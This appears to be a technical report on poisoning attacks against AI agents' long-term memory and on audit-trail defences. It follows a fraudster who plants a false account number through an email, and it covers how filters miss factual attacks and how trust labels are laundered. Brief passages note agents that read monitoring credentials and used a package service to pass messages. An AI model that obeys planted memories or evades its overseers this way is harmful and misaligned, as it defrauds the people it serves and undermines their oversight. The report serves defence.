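Sunil and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. They tested one pair of patients and one final question, and their attacker asked two to four questions, compared with 15 in Dong and colleagues' original study. They also matched memories by counting differences in spelling, while the original study compared meanings. When Dong and colleagues ran a similar check with up to 100 harmless questions mixed in, the attack's success rate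 fell from 69% to 31% on one set of hospital records but stayed near 98% for the shopping agent.

Yang and colleagues ran a better test, with a newer model and about 48 earlier conversations already in memory. The attack worked in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. These low rates added up over a series of tasks, though. With Memora, a system that links short facts to the sessions they came from, the attack worked at least once in 45% of runs.

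A large memory gives little protection to an agent that looks up a supplier's file by name. Once the fraudster's number replaces the real one in that file, the agent retrieves it even if the memory holds thousands of other entries. A company could restore some protection by having the harness keep the old number next to the new one and flag the difference.

Newer models do not reliably solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues tested the rewritten attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-Luna. With A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta and Mem0, the older model obeyed the attacker's text when first reading it in 48–65% of runs, compared with 4–26% for Luna. In later sessions, Luna carried out the attack more often than the older model with all four systems. With A-MEM, it did so in 44% of later tasks, compared with 24% for the older model. The researchers had tuned the attacks against Luna, which may explain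 much of this reversal. Still, Luna's better resistance on first reading did not carry over to the same text retrieved from memory.

### Attempts to plant recommendations

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns advertising. *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, February 2026) describes websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons open the reader's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

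Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies while reviewing links in 60 days of email traffic. All came from real businesses promoting themselves, including at least one security company. Several promoted health or financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do real harm. Free software lets website owners easily add such a button.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases. The counts also cover only links sent by email, so they don't measure how common the practice is on the web.

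When the reader clicks the button, the prompt reaches the assistant as though the reader had typed it, so a rule that only the user may add memories would not block it. If Maria clicked such a button on a paper seller's website and later asked the assistant to suggest suppliers, it could favour that seller, and its records would show Maria as the source of the preference.

Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links for URLs that contain both an AI assistant's name and words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Its sample searches cover at most the past 30 days. A match means that someone received or clicked such a link, but someone has to check the assistant's memory settings to find out whether it saved anything.

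### What filters can catch

Dash and colleagues tested four existing filters for prompt injection to see whether they would also stop attacks on memory. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It detected 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The others did worse:

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
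| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% |

For an agent that reads 100 emails a week, PromptArmor's false alarms would interrupt about one legitimate message. That is a minor problem compared with the attacks it misses. It caught 84% of attacks that contained commands or repeated the same message, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or working procedures. If a fraudster sent two invoices of the second kind and PromptArmor judged each independently, at least one would get through 82% of the time. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks lowered its detection rate to 61.6% and raised its false alarm rate to 2.67%.

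The white-text attack contains a command, so a filter has a fair chance of detecting it. A forged invoice with a different account number contains nothing unusual, because suppliers put account numbers on invoices and the agent's job is to save them. A filter that checks only the text cannot detect that the number is wrong.

Other checks have similar problems. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for their attack. With a prompt written for the hospital agent, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on one dataset, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of the same hospital questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. Attackers can also design around simple filters. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that its attack on agents that save only selected information remains effective when a defender rewords the text or screens out passages to which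 a language model assigns low probability.

Sunil and colleagues had a model give each candidate memory a trust score and saved only the memories with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned, and every poisoned entry had received the maximum score. The model's confidence was a poor measure of whether an entry was safe.

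The A-MemGuard defence compares memories and looks for any that disagree with the rest. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that this cannot work for plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare. The supplier's account number is such a fact, and if the file holds only one number, nothing contradicts it. Comparison would probably also fail when most of the retrieved entries are poisoned, as they were in most AgentPoison tests.

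Stricter rules about what an agent may save look more promising than better detection. Dash and colleagues recommend telling agents precisely what they may store, and they cite OpenClaw's more cautious behavior as one reason it saved about half as many malicious messages as HERMES. However, a cautious agent also saves less of what is useful. For the accounts agent, this matters little when an email gives a new account number, since the agent can wait to save it until someone has phoned the supplier.

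### Cleaning up afterwards

If an attack is missed, the company may learn of the false number only when the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. Deleting the false entry may not end the problem, because an agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record can carry the attacker's message into later sessions. Yang and colleagues found such spreading in all five memory systems. With the rewritten attacks, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned entries retrieved at least one that the original attack had not created directly.

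The researchers could trace the spread of the false memory because they had saved copies of the agent's memory before and after the attack and recorded what each later session retrieved. A company that keeps only the current contents of its agent's memory can see a fraudster's account number in a supplier's file, but it can't tell which email the number came from, which other entries the agent based on it, or how many payments have already used it.

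## How a memory audit trail would work

A company can answer those questions only if it recorded, at the time, what happened to the agent's memory. A memory audit trail is a protected set of these records. The designs researchers proposed in 2026 mostly combine older methods of protecting logs with labels that show how far an agent should trust each memory.

### Tracing a payment back to an email

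Suppose a fraudster emails Maria's company on Monday with a new account number for the paper supplier, and the accounts agent saves it in the supplier's file. On Tuesday the harness merges that file with those of a courier and a cleaning firm into one summary of regular suppliers. On Thursday, in a new session, the agent reads the summary and prepares a payment of £4,200 to the fraudster's account. The payment service in this example has no list of account numbers of its own. On Friday, before releasing the week's payments, someone in finance notices that the number differs from the one on an old bank statement.

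An investigator with a full audit trail could proceed as follows:

1. The payment's record identifies the session that requested it and the memories which that session had read. One of them, Tuesday's summary, contains the account number in the payment.
2. The summary's record lists the three files behind it. Only the paper supplier's file contains the number.
3. That file's record gives the identifier and hash of Monday's email. The investigator finds the email in the mail archive and checks that its hash matches.
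4. The investigator then works forwards from the false entry, looking for every memory derived from it and every session that read one. It turns out that on Wednesday the agent used the summary to answer a colleague's question about the supplier's bank details, so the colleague now has the false number too.

The forward search is necessary because false memories spread, as they did in all five memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested. A log of writes alone would not have included Wednesday's question, because the agent saved nothing new.

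The main records in this case would be:

| Field | Monday's file | Tuesday's summary | Thursday's read | Thursday's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program responsible | Accounts agent, copy 7 | Harness, copy 3 | Accounts agent, copy 5 | Accounts agent, copy 5 |
| Original source | Outside email | Outside email; details Maria entered | Same as the summary | Same, plus Thursday's invoice |
| Time | Monday 09:14 | Tuesday 16:40 | Thursday 11:05 | Thursday 11:06 |
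| Content hash | Of the saved file | Of the summary | Of the text returned | Of the payment request |
| Direct parents | The email | Three supplier files | The summary | The read and the invoice |

These records have to come from software outside the model. The memory service can record reads and writes, taking the program's name from its certificate, and the payment proxy can record payments. The memory service should save the record of a read before it returns the text, because otherwise a crash between the two steps would leave a read with no record.

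*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a similar record for each memory entry. The record contains the text, the writer, the time, a trust level, a hash of the original source, a hash of the prompt at the time of writing, and a list of parent entries with an estimate of how much each contributed. The writer signs all of this. If someone saved a copy of the prompt, an investigator can use the prompt hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. The format has no field for later reads, so Maria's company would need separate records to find Wednesday's question.

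*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests also recording each entry's expiry date and the session that produced it. If the company learned that an attacker had compromised a session, it could then quarantine everything the agent saved during that session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, includes an entry's later use in consequential decisions among the factors for judging a memory, which is another reason to log reads.

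### Hash chains and signed checkpoints

An intruder who could edit these records could replace the fraudster's email address with the supplier's. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous hash in each new one. If e_i is the i-th record and h_0 is an agreed starting value, then

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two values. Changing Monday's record changes its hash, which changes the hash after it, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the results no longer match the stored hashes. Adding a record takes only one new hash, however long the log has become.

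The chain alone doesn't stop an intruder who controls the whole log. After editing Monday's record, the intruder can recalculate every later hash so that the chain is consistent again. An ordinary computer can do this for a million records in seconds.

Signed checkpoints close most of this gap. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the log service signs the latest position in the log, its hash and the time. It sends this checkpoint to a system that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change. If someone rewrites the chain, it won't match the saved checkpoints. An intruder who also stole the signing key could sign new checkpoints but couldn't alter the old copies. But OpenAI's agents read credentials for its security monitoring tool in July, and a checkpoint store would add little if the same stolen credentials could open it.

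Records made since the last checkpoint can still be altered. An intruder who took over the log service at 11:50 could rewrite everything logged since 11:00, including the record of the payment at 11:06. The company could shorten the gap between checkpoints by making one immediately after each payment request.

### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

Suppose the company's insurer wants proof that Tuesday's summary was in the log by the end of that day. If the log used a hash chain and the insurer had only the newest hash, the insurer would need every later record to recalculate the chain. For a record halfway through a log of 1,048,576 1-kilobyte records, the insurer would need more than 500 megabytes of data, and those records would reveal other suppliers' details.

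A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. Take a log of only four records, with hashes L₁ to L₄. The log service calculates

N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

root = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

and puts the root in the signed checkpoint. To prove that the second record is in the log, the company sends the record, L₁ and N₃₄. The insurer hashes the record to get L₂, combines it with L₁ to get N₁₂, combines that with N₃₄, and compares the result with the root. It learns nothing useful about the other three records.

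Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order.

Ouyang and Hou use a Merkle tree for their memory entries, and their software checks an entry's signature and its place in the tree before the entry reaches the model. The tree makes checking cheaper but doesn't detect more kinds of alteration than a chain with the same checkpoints:

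| Alteration | Hash chain alone | Chain with outside checkpoints | Merkle tree with outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old record | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Someone edits a record and recalculates all the hashes that depend on it | Misses | Detects if a checkpoint covers the record | Detects if a checkpoint covers the record |
| Someone removes the newest records | Misses | Detects if a checkpoint covers them | Detects if a checkpoint covers them |
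| The company shows two auditors different logs | Misses | Detects if they compare checkpoints | Detects if they compare checkpoints |
| Nobody recorded the event | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The record is accurate but the account number is false | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| *Data needed to prove that one record is present* | *Every later record* | *Records up to the next checkpoint* | *20 hashes for 1,048,576 records* |

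### Trust labels that survive a summary

Software has to check where the number came from before Thursday's payment goes ahead, because a log alone wouldn't stop it. A provenance label makes this check possible by recording how far the company trusts an item's source.

The label has to follow the information when the agent rewrites it, because by Tuesday the number is in a summary that the company's own harness wrote and signed. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this "laundering" and describes two other forms. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so the copies seem to confirm one another.

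The standard remedy is to give a derived item the trust level of its least trusted source. If an item d has parents p₁ to p_k, and t is the trust level, then

t(d) = min(t(p₁), …, t(p_k))

Suppose outside emails have level 0, the agent's own notes level 1, and details entered by Maria level 2. Tuesday's summary combines one file at level 0 with two at level 2, so it gets level 0, the lowest of the three. Summarizing it again would not raise its level. The rule applies an old computer security principle, named after Kenneth Biba, that untrustworthy input must not make an item more trusted.

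In Louck's system, an item at the lowest level can't justify a payment or any other consequential action. The agent can use its own notes to inform an answer but not to authorise an action. The system would therefore block Thursday's payment unless two independent trusted sources confirmed the account number or a user approved that exact payment. The approval covers the tool, the account number, the amount, the time and a single-use number, so a hijacked agent couldn't get approval for one account and then pay another.

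Louck tested this with eight models. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time both with no defence and with a defence that scored how suspicious the text looked. They succeeded 47% of the time with a defence that traced each memory's recorded sources, and never against Louck's system. The result shows that the rule blocks these attacks when the original labels are right, which the system assumes. Louck also wrote the benchmark and built the tested versions of the competing defences, so an independent test could well give a different gap between them and Louck's system. In a separate comparison, removing the tamper-evident log changed neither the success of attacks nor the agent's usefulness, as expected, because the log only records decisions.

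Labels based on the writer's reputation would work less well here. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent created each memory, how the memory arrived, every later change, and the agent's trust score at the time of writing. The score falls if the agent repeatedly saves contradictory information. But the accounts agent has behaved well for months, so Monday's file would probably have a high score.

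### AgentKernel's labels for single memories

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a security layer through which an agent would reach its model, tools and storage only by three controlled interfaces. A storage gateway would enforce the rules on who may read or share a memory, and memories would be private by default. The system would also mark retrieved memories as data that the model should not treat as instructions, and sign a record of each action with a key that the agent can't read.

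Each memory gets a label with two parts, one for trust and one for secrecy. Suppose that one of the accounts agent's sessions contains a note from Maria about the date the courier likes to receive payment (trusted and public), a confidential contract (trusted and secret), and the fraudster's email (untrusted and public). Labelling everything from the session by its worst parts would make every memory untrusted and secret, including the courier's date. Zou and colleagues label each item separately, in five steps:

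1. The system splits the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It extracts the items that may be worth remembering, such as the courier's date and the paper supplier's account number.
3. For each item, it works out which segments support it. Maria's note supports the date, and the email supports the account number.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label that still leaves the item adequately supported. A setting called λ limits how much usefulness the item may lose.
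5. If several labels qualify and none is less restrictive than another in both parts, it keeps them all. For example, a supplier's address might appear in both a secret contract and an untrusted web page.

The courier's date ends up trusted and public, and the account number untrusted and public. Both labels are more useful than "untrusted and secret".

The third step is the weak point because the attacker writes some of the text that the system has to match. If the fraudster writes in an email "as agreed in our contract, please pay account 40718823", the system might attribute the account number to the contract and label it trusted. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that text designed to blur the boundaries between sources could lead the system to assign too much trust. They accept this risk to keep memory usable, and rely on limits on the agent's tools as a second defence. Those limits would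 offer little protection here because the accounts agent has permission to make payments.

Zou and colleagues give no test results or measurements for AgentKernel. They say that this work is still pending, including how fast the label search would run over millions of entries and how accurate the labels would stay under attack. The design is a reasoned proposal, and it has less evidence behind it than the two systems with which it has most in common:

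| | Zou and colleagues | Ouyang and Hou | Louck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Trust and secrecy | Trust | Trust |
| How the system identifies sources | Matches each item to segments of the conversation | Counts everything recently retrieved, or has a model score each candidate | Gives each item the lowest trust level among its inputs |
| How a blocked action can go ahead | A person may confirm high-impact actions | Software substitutes a value from a trusted source, or a user decides | Two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval |
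| Log | Signed records of actions | Merkle tree of signed memory entries | Hash chain of writes and decisions |
| Tests | None | Scripted attacks and small runs with live models | Louck's own benchmark with eight models |

### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

The least-trusted-source rule can only lower an item's trust, so over time it may make most of the memory unusable for decisions. Security researchers call this label creep. Suppose 5% of an agent's entries come from untrusted sources and each summary combines ten entries chosen at random. The chance that a summary contains an untrusted entry is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the harness then merges ten such summaries, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The accounts agent starts with a larger share of untrusted entries, because most of what it reads comes from outside.

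Ouyang and Hou measured the effect on 13 legitimate actions that an agent had to take with both trusted and untrusted text in its prompt. A rule that labelled the whole prompt by its least trusted part allowed none of them. A rule that checked the source of each important value allowed nine and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. The tests were scripted, but checking each value would help the accounts agent for the same reason. The company could let an outside invoice set the amount of a payment, within the usual limit, while accepting account numbers only from a trusted source. If a trusted bill contained the right account number, Ouyang and Hou's software could replace the fraudster's number with it, continue with the payment and record the change.

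A looser way to limit label creep is to ignore parents that contributed little. Ouyang and Hou's method can use a second model to score each parent from 0 to 1 and count only those above a threshold. In one of their scripted examples, the score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth summary it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, that summary loses the untrusted label, even though the false information may remain. An attacker can also write text that makes the untrusted parent look unimportant.

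The default setting makes this worse because it trusts any entry with no parent above the threshold. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no known parents. It closed the gap in the scripted test, but it also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, a user's instruction to send an email later. For payments, the stricter setting seems clearly better, since Maria can easily confirm her own instruction.

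Any such system also needs a way to restore trust. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, the agent went from completing 96% of legitimate tasks to 77%. For Maria's company, that confirmation could come from the phone call to a supplier whose account has changed.

### Storage and delay

The basic records take up little space. If each of 100 invoices a week produced five 1-kilobyte records, the company would store about 26 megabytes a year and take almost 40 years to fill the million-record tree. Keeping the full prompts, at three model calls per invoice and 400 kilobytes per prompt, would add about 6 gigabytes a year, which is still cheap to store. Protecting the prompts may cost more than storing them, because they contain the suppliers' bank details and whatever else the agent read.

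Louck proposes compacting old log entries after each Merkle checkpoint to save space. For an agent with so few records, the space saved isn't worth the loss of detail. A company should keep the record of Monday's email for at least as long as the agent can use anything derived from that email.

The checks are also fast. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements, writing a signed entry took 0.21 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.72 milliseconds. Together, that is less than 1% of the time a model takes to give even a quick, 100-millisecond reply. Louck's label check took about a millionth of a second, while asking a model whether a memory looked malicious took roughly two seconds. Having a model score the parents of every new entry would therefore take far longer than all the cryptography.

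Producing Merkle proofs could become slow in a careless implementation. Ouyang and Hou say that the time grows with the number of levels in the tree, so it should double when the log grows from 16 entries to 256. In their measurements it rose 18-fold, from 0.016 to 0.30 milliseconds, so their software's work appears to grow in proportion to the size of the log. If that continued, one proof from a log of 1,048,576 entries would take about 1.2 seconds. Software that saved the intermediate hashes would need to look up only 20 of them for that proof.

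### Unchanged, complete and true

An audit trail might support three claims about Thursday's payment: that nobody has altered the records, that they include everything relevant, and that the information in them is correct. The evidence for the first is strong if the recalculated hashes match a checkpoint stored elsewhere, because to change the records undetected, someone would have to break SHA-256 or change the outside copy too.

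Whether the trail is complete depends on how the company built the system. If an administrator can edit the memory database directly, or the agent can open its memory files without going through the memory service, some events will leave no record, and the hashes will still match. Zou and colleagues say AgentKernel's guarantees likewise fail if the agent has any other route to its storage. A missing parent is harder to notice. If the harness had omitted the paper supplier's file from the list of Tuesday's sources, the record would still have been genuine and signed, but the investigator could not have traced it back to that file.

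The company can look for gaps by comparing the log with independent records. The payment service's list should contain the same payments as the audit trail. Each night, software could hash every entry in memory and compare the result with the last recorded hash, which would expose an unrecorded write that was still in place. Nothing similar works for reads, because reading a file doesn't change it. The best protection is to allow access to memory only through the memory service. Even a complete list of reads shows only what was in the agent's prompt, not what caused its decision.

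Cryptography helps least in checking whether the account number is right. The records prove that an email with a certain hash arrived on Monday and that the number in it reached Thursday's payment. They would look the same if the paper supplier had changed banks, so someone in finance still has to phone the supplier. If the supplier says its account never changed, the audit trail identifies what to correct: Monday's file, Tuesday's summary, the payment waiting for release and the answer the agent gave on Wednesday.

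## What a memory audit cannot yet establish

Correcting the four items found through the audit trail would end the fraud only if no other copy of the fraudster's number remains and the records list everything the agent derived from that number. Researchers have no reliable way to guarantee either condition. They also can't yet say with much confidence which memory caused a payment, prove that a deleted memory is gone, or audit an agent without exposing other people's data.

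### Memory outside the memory store

A memory service records only what passes through it, and the accounts agent can keep information elsewhere. On Wednesday it might have copied the fraudster's number into a spreadsheet of payments due. Its answer to Maria's colleague is in a mailbox that the agent may read again. The harness may carry the number over in a compacted conversation, and in Codex, operators can't read part of that conversation. If the company later trains its model on records of past sessions, the number could end up in the model's weights. In July, OpenAI's agents kept information in yet another place by using a package service as a message board.

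These writes look normal. An agent that saves a spreadsheet is using a permission it needs, and Zou and colleagues point out that the operating system can't detect when the text came from a poisoned memory.

Even the declared store can have hidden parts. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read Mem0's code and found a second, unencrypted database of raw messages and old versions of memories. Mem0's delete command copies the deleted text into that database. They gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then deleted every memory about the secrets. No current memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still on the disk.

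Model weights are harder to inspect than a disk, because nobody can list the facts in them. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that worked on historical finance tasks using only documents from before a cutoff date. Separate questions showed that the Qwen and DeepSeek models behind the agents knew later facts. The researchers predicted that the agents would lean towards the company whose later history the model remembered better. Neither model's agents did, and DeepSeek's leaned the other way. An auditor may therefore find a fact in the weights and still not know whether it affected what the agent did.

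A company could measure how much its agent remembers outside the declared store by planting invented facts. It could give the agent several hundred during ordinary work, empty the store, and then question the agent and search its files, caches and messages. Any planted fact that turned up would have been in undeclared memory. If the company planted 300 facts and none turned up, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such facts persist outside the store. Publishing such a result for an agent with real tools would be progress, but the result would cover only the places the company searched and the questions it asked.

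### Summaries that lose their sources

An investigator follows a memory's recorded sources, but these may be incomplete. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that software had written from long conversations. They compared each memory first with the passages it cited and then with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the same conversation. The extra passages supported nearly 60% of the memories that had seemed unsupported, so an investigator who relied on the citations alone would have wrongly doubted them.

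After the wider search, 17–21% of the memories still lacked support. Some combined true facts into a claim that nobody had made. For example, the paper supplier might write that it is thinking of changing banks, and a later email might mention a new account number. A summary that says "the supplier has changed banks" would report a plan as something that had happened, even though both messages are genuine.

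Liu and Zhao had three open models decide whether to accept each memory, and the models accepted 59–89% of the unsupported ones. With more of the conversation, Qwen kept 93.8% of valid memories with incomplete citations, up from 82.1%, but it still accepted 80.8% of the unsupported memories. Asking a model to check extra details that were true could make it reject more valid memories. Most of the reference labels also came from models, so the exact rates are uncertain.

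A company could avoid relying on citations by recording everything in the prompt as a source. Ameur and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen model that summarised conversations and also read earlier summaries. The record omitted nothing that was in the prompt, but an investigator would have to read an average of 167 original messages for each memory. They also tried recording only the three items most similar to each memory, but this missed some real sources.

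Embeddings, the lists of numbers in a vector store, make tracing even harder. A person can't tell where an embedding came from by reading it, but software can recover much of the original text from it. In one of Ameur and colleagues' tests, an attacker could use embeddings left over after an ordinary deletion to pick the true secret from 100 similar sentences in 26 of 35 cases.

The research literature has the same gap. *Same Ranking, Different Winner* (2026) reviews 11 papers on conversational memory. All of them describe systems that transform what they store, but none fully explains how to trace the result back to its source.

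The most practical improvement so far is to give the model less to read. When Ameur and colleagues had a model write memories from four messages at a time, without earlier summaries, the average number of source messages fell to 3.8. The accounts agent could write each supplier's file from one email. For memories that must combine many sources, progress would mean a checker that keeps 95% of valid memories and accepts fewer than 5% of unsupported ones on human-labelled examples.

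### Which memory caused the payment

Even a complete audit trail cannot show whether the false summary caused the payment, because Thursday's prompt also contained an invoice that might have led to the same payment. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) likewise states that its records of which memories were derived from others are descriptive and cannot establish a causal effect.

Reading finished transcripts can mislead in a similar way. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) looked at where the harmful text came from in 9,199 successful attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried it in 84.9% of the attacks, but the benchmark had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of its tasks. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing from the first figure about how agents react or whether such responses are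 especially dangerous.

A replay test looks for the cause by running the agent again without one memory. If M is the agent's whole memory, the influence of entry i is

I(i) = P(action | M) − P(action | M without entry i)

A score of 1 means the action always happens with the entry and never without it, and a score of 0 means removing the entry makes no difference.

This test fails when the memory contains copies. Suppose Monday's file and Tuesday's summary both contain the fraudster's number, Thursday's session can retrieve either, and the agent pays the fraudster whenever it sees the number:

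| Memory during the replay | Probability of paying the fraudster | Influence of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both entries present | 1 | |
| Without Monday's file | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Without Tuesday's summary | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Without either | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both false entries score zero, so a company that deleted only high-scoring entries would keep them and go on paying the fraudster.

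The same weakness appears in experiments. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined replay with a search for entries that contradict their neighbours to clean up memory after the MINJA attack. When poisoned entries made up 15–20% of memory, the combined method cut the attack's success rate from 50–83% to 0–10%, while replay alone left it at 28–48%. At about 25% contamination, the combined method left success rates of 40–87%, because the remaining poisoned entries kept the behaviour going and no longer looked unusual. The good results also depended on the weight given to replay. With GPT-4o answering questions, a weight of 0.6 cut the success rate to zero, but 0.4 left it at 34% and 0.8 at 29%. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for their main results, so a company with different data might not find the right weight.

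Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the blame between copies. The method averages an entry's effect over every order in which an auditor could remove the entries. In the example, removing the first copy has no effect and removing the second has an effect of 1, so each copy scores ½. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its validation used only two synthetic models. An exact calculation for 500 entries would need a result for each of 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, so auditors can only estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

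Even the simple test takes a lot of computing. With 500 entries and 20 replays each, it needs 10,000 runs, plus 20 with the memory intact. At a minute per run, that is about seven days. Testing every pair of entries would take 124,750 × 20, or about 2.5 million runs, which would last almost five years. Running many replays at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing. A reliable log of reads would reduce both. If it showed that Thursday's session read only eight entries, the single-entry test would need 180 runs and take three hours. The company could also remove all the entries derived from Monday's email together, which would expose the two copies in one test if the recorded lineage is correct.

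Twenty replays may not be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in about half of the runs. The standard error of the difference between two sets of 20 runs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.16

which gives a 95% margin of about 31 percentage points either way. An entry that raised the chance of payment by ten points would be lost in the noise. Reducing the margin to ten points takes about 190 runs per entry, or 95,000 for the whole memory. Chance would also produce false suspects. At the usual 5% significance level, about 25 of 500 harmless entries would appear to matter.

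*DriftGuard* (2026) reduces the noise by starting each pair of runs from the same saved state with the same random seed. It rewrites the suspect part of a memory instead of deleting the whole entry, which avoids removing useful content. It then takes a majority vote over three pairs. But if a memory changes the action in 30% of pairs, the change will appear in at least two of the three only 22% of the time.

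A saved state may also be incomplete even when its hash matches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restored them with matching hashes. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added randomness, but the simulated tools sometimes failed at random. With a 5% failure rate, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and with a 20% rate they differed in 20. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position. Restoring that position made all 24 match.

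Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so an auditor who compared only the copies would have missed the error. The final task scores did not change either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run, and say that none of the earlier methods they reviewed does so. An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model. The auditor then has to show that actions occur about as often in the replay as in the original run, within a margin set beforehand.

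A replay also has to reproduce the outside world as it was during the original run. If the payment service already lists Thursday's payment, a replayed agent may see it and decide not to pay again, whatever its memory contains. A method for finding duplicated false entries in an agent running on a hosted model would be a convincing advance if it came with a reported false alarm rate and a measure of how closely its replays match the original.

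### Erasing a memory and keeping the record

An audit needs old information, but the people described in that information may have a right to have it erased. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. But Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use those systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

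The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use, so the accounts agent may never fall under these rules, although an agent that screens job applicants would.

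The two laws conflict less than they first appear to. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act also requires a record of events, but that record need not include a full copy of the agent's memory. If an applicant asked for erasure, the company might keep a record that the agent read entry 4127 at 10:05 and erase the entry's text. An auditor could not then determine whether a false statement in that entry led to a rejection.

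A hash in the log can also reveal the deleted text. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all in minutes to see which one matches. The same attack works on the hash of a short file with a predictable layout. Adding a long random value before hashing, and destroying that value along with the file, prevents this.

Some systems help auditors by hiding outdated memories instead of erasing them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which keeps every old version of a memory but leaves outdated ones out of normal searches. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the most common form of forgetting also keeps old memories in storage but ranks them lower in searches.

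Encryption offers a possible compromise. The company encrypts each memory under its own key and destroys the key when someone asks for erasure. The unreadable text can then remain in backups and in a tamper-evident log without breaking any hashes. Ameur and colleagues tested whether this works when a model has already copied the information elsewhere. They added 71 secrets, such as door codes, to ten long conversations, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write the agent's memory, and then asked for the secrets to be forgotten. Their simulated attacker obtained every file and all the current keys:

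| Deletion method | Secrets the attacker recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Deleting the original messages from the database | 70 |
| Destroying a separate key for each original message | 67 |
| Destroying keys linked to the three most similar sources | 13 (the topic only) |
| Destroying keys linked to everything the model had read | 0 |

Destroying separate keys achieved almost nothing because 60 of the 71 secrets appeared word for word in the model's summaries, which had their own keys.

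The method that worked, Linera, calculates a memory's key from the keys of its sources. If a memory d has sources with keys k₁ to k_m, and s_d is a secret value of its own, then

k_d = KDF(k₁ ‖ … ‖ k_m ‖ s_d)

where KDF is a function that turns secret values into a new key. The system recalculates keys when it needs them, from a master secret. To forget a message, it replaces the master secret with a version that can produce every key except that message's. In the supplier example, the key to Monday's file depends on the email's key, and the key to Tuesday's summary depends on the file's. Forgetting the email makes all three unreadable, even in old backups, and the company doesn't have to find the copies first.

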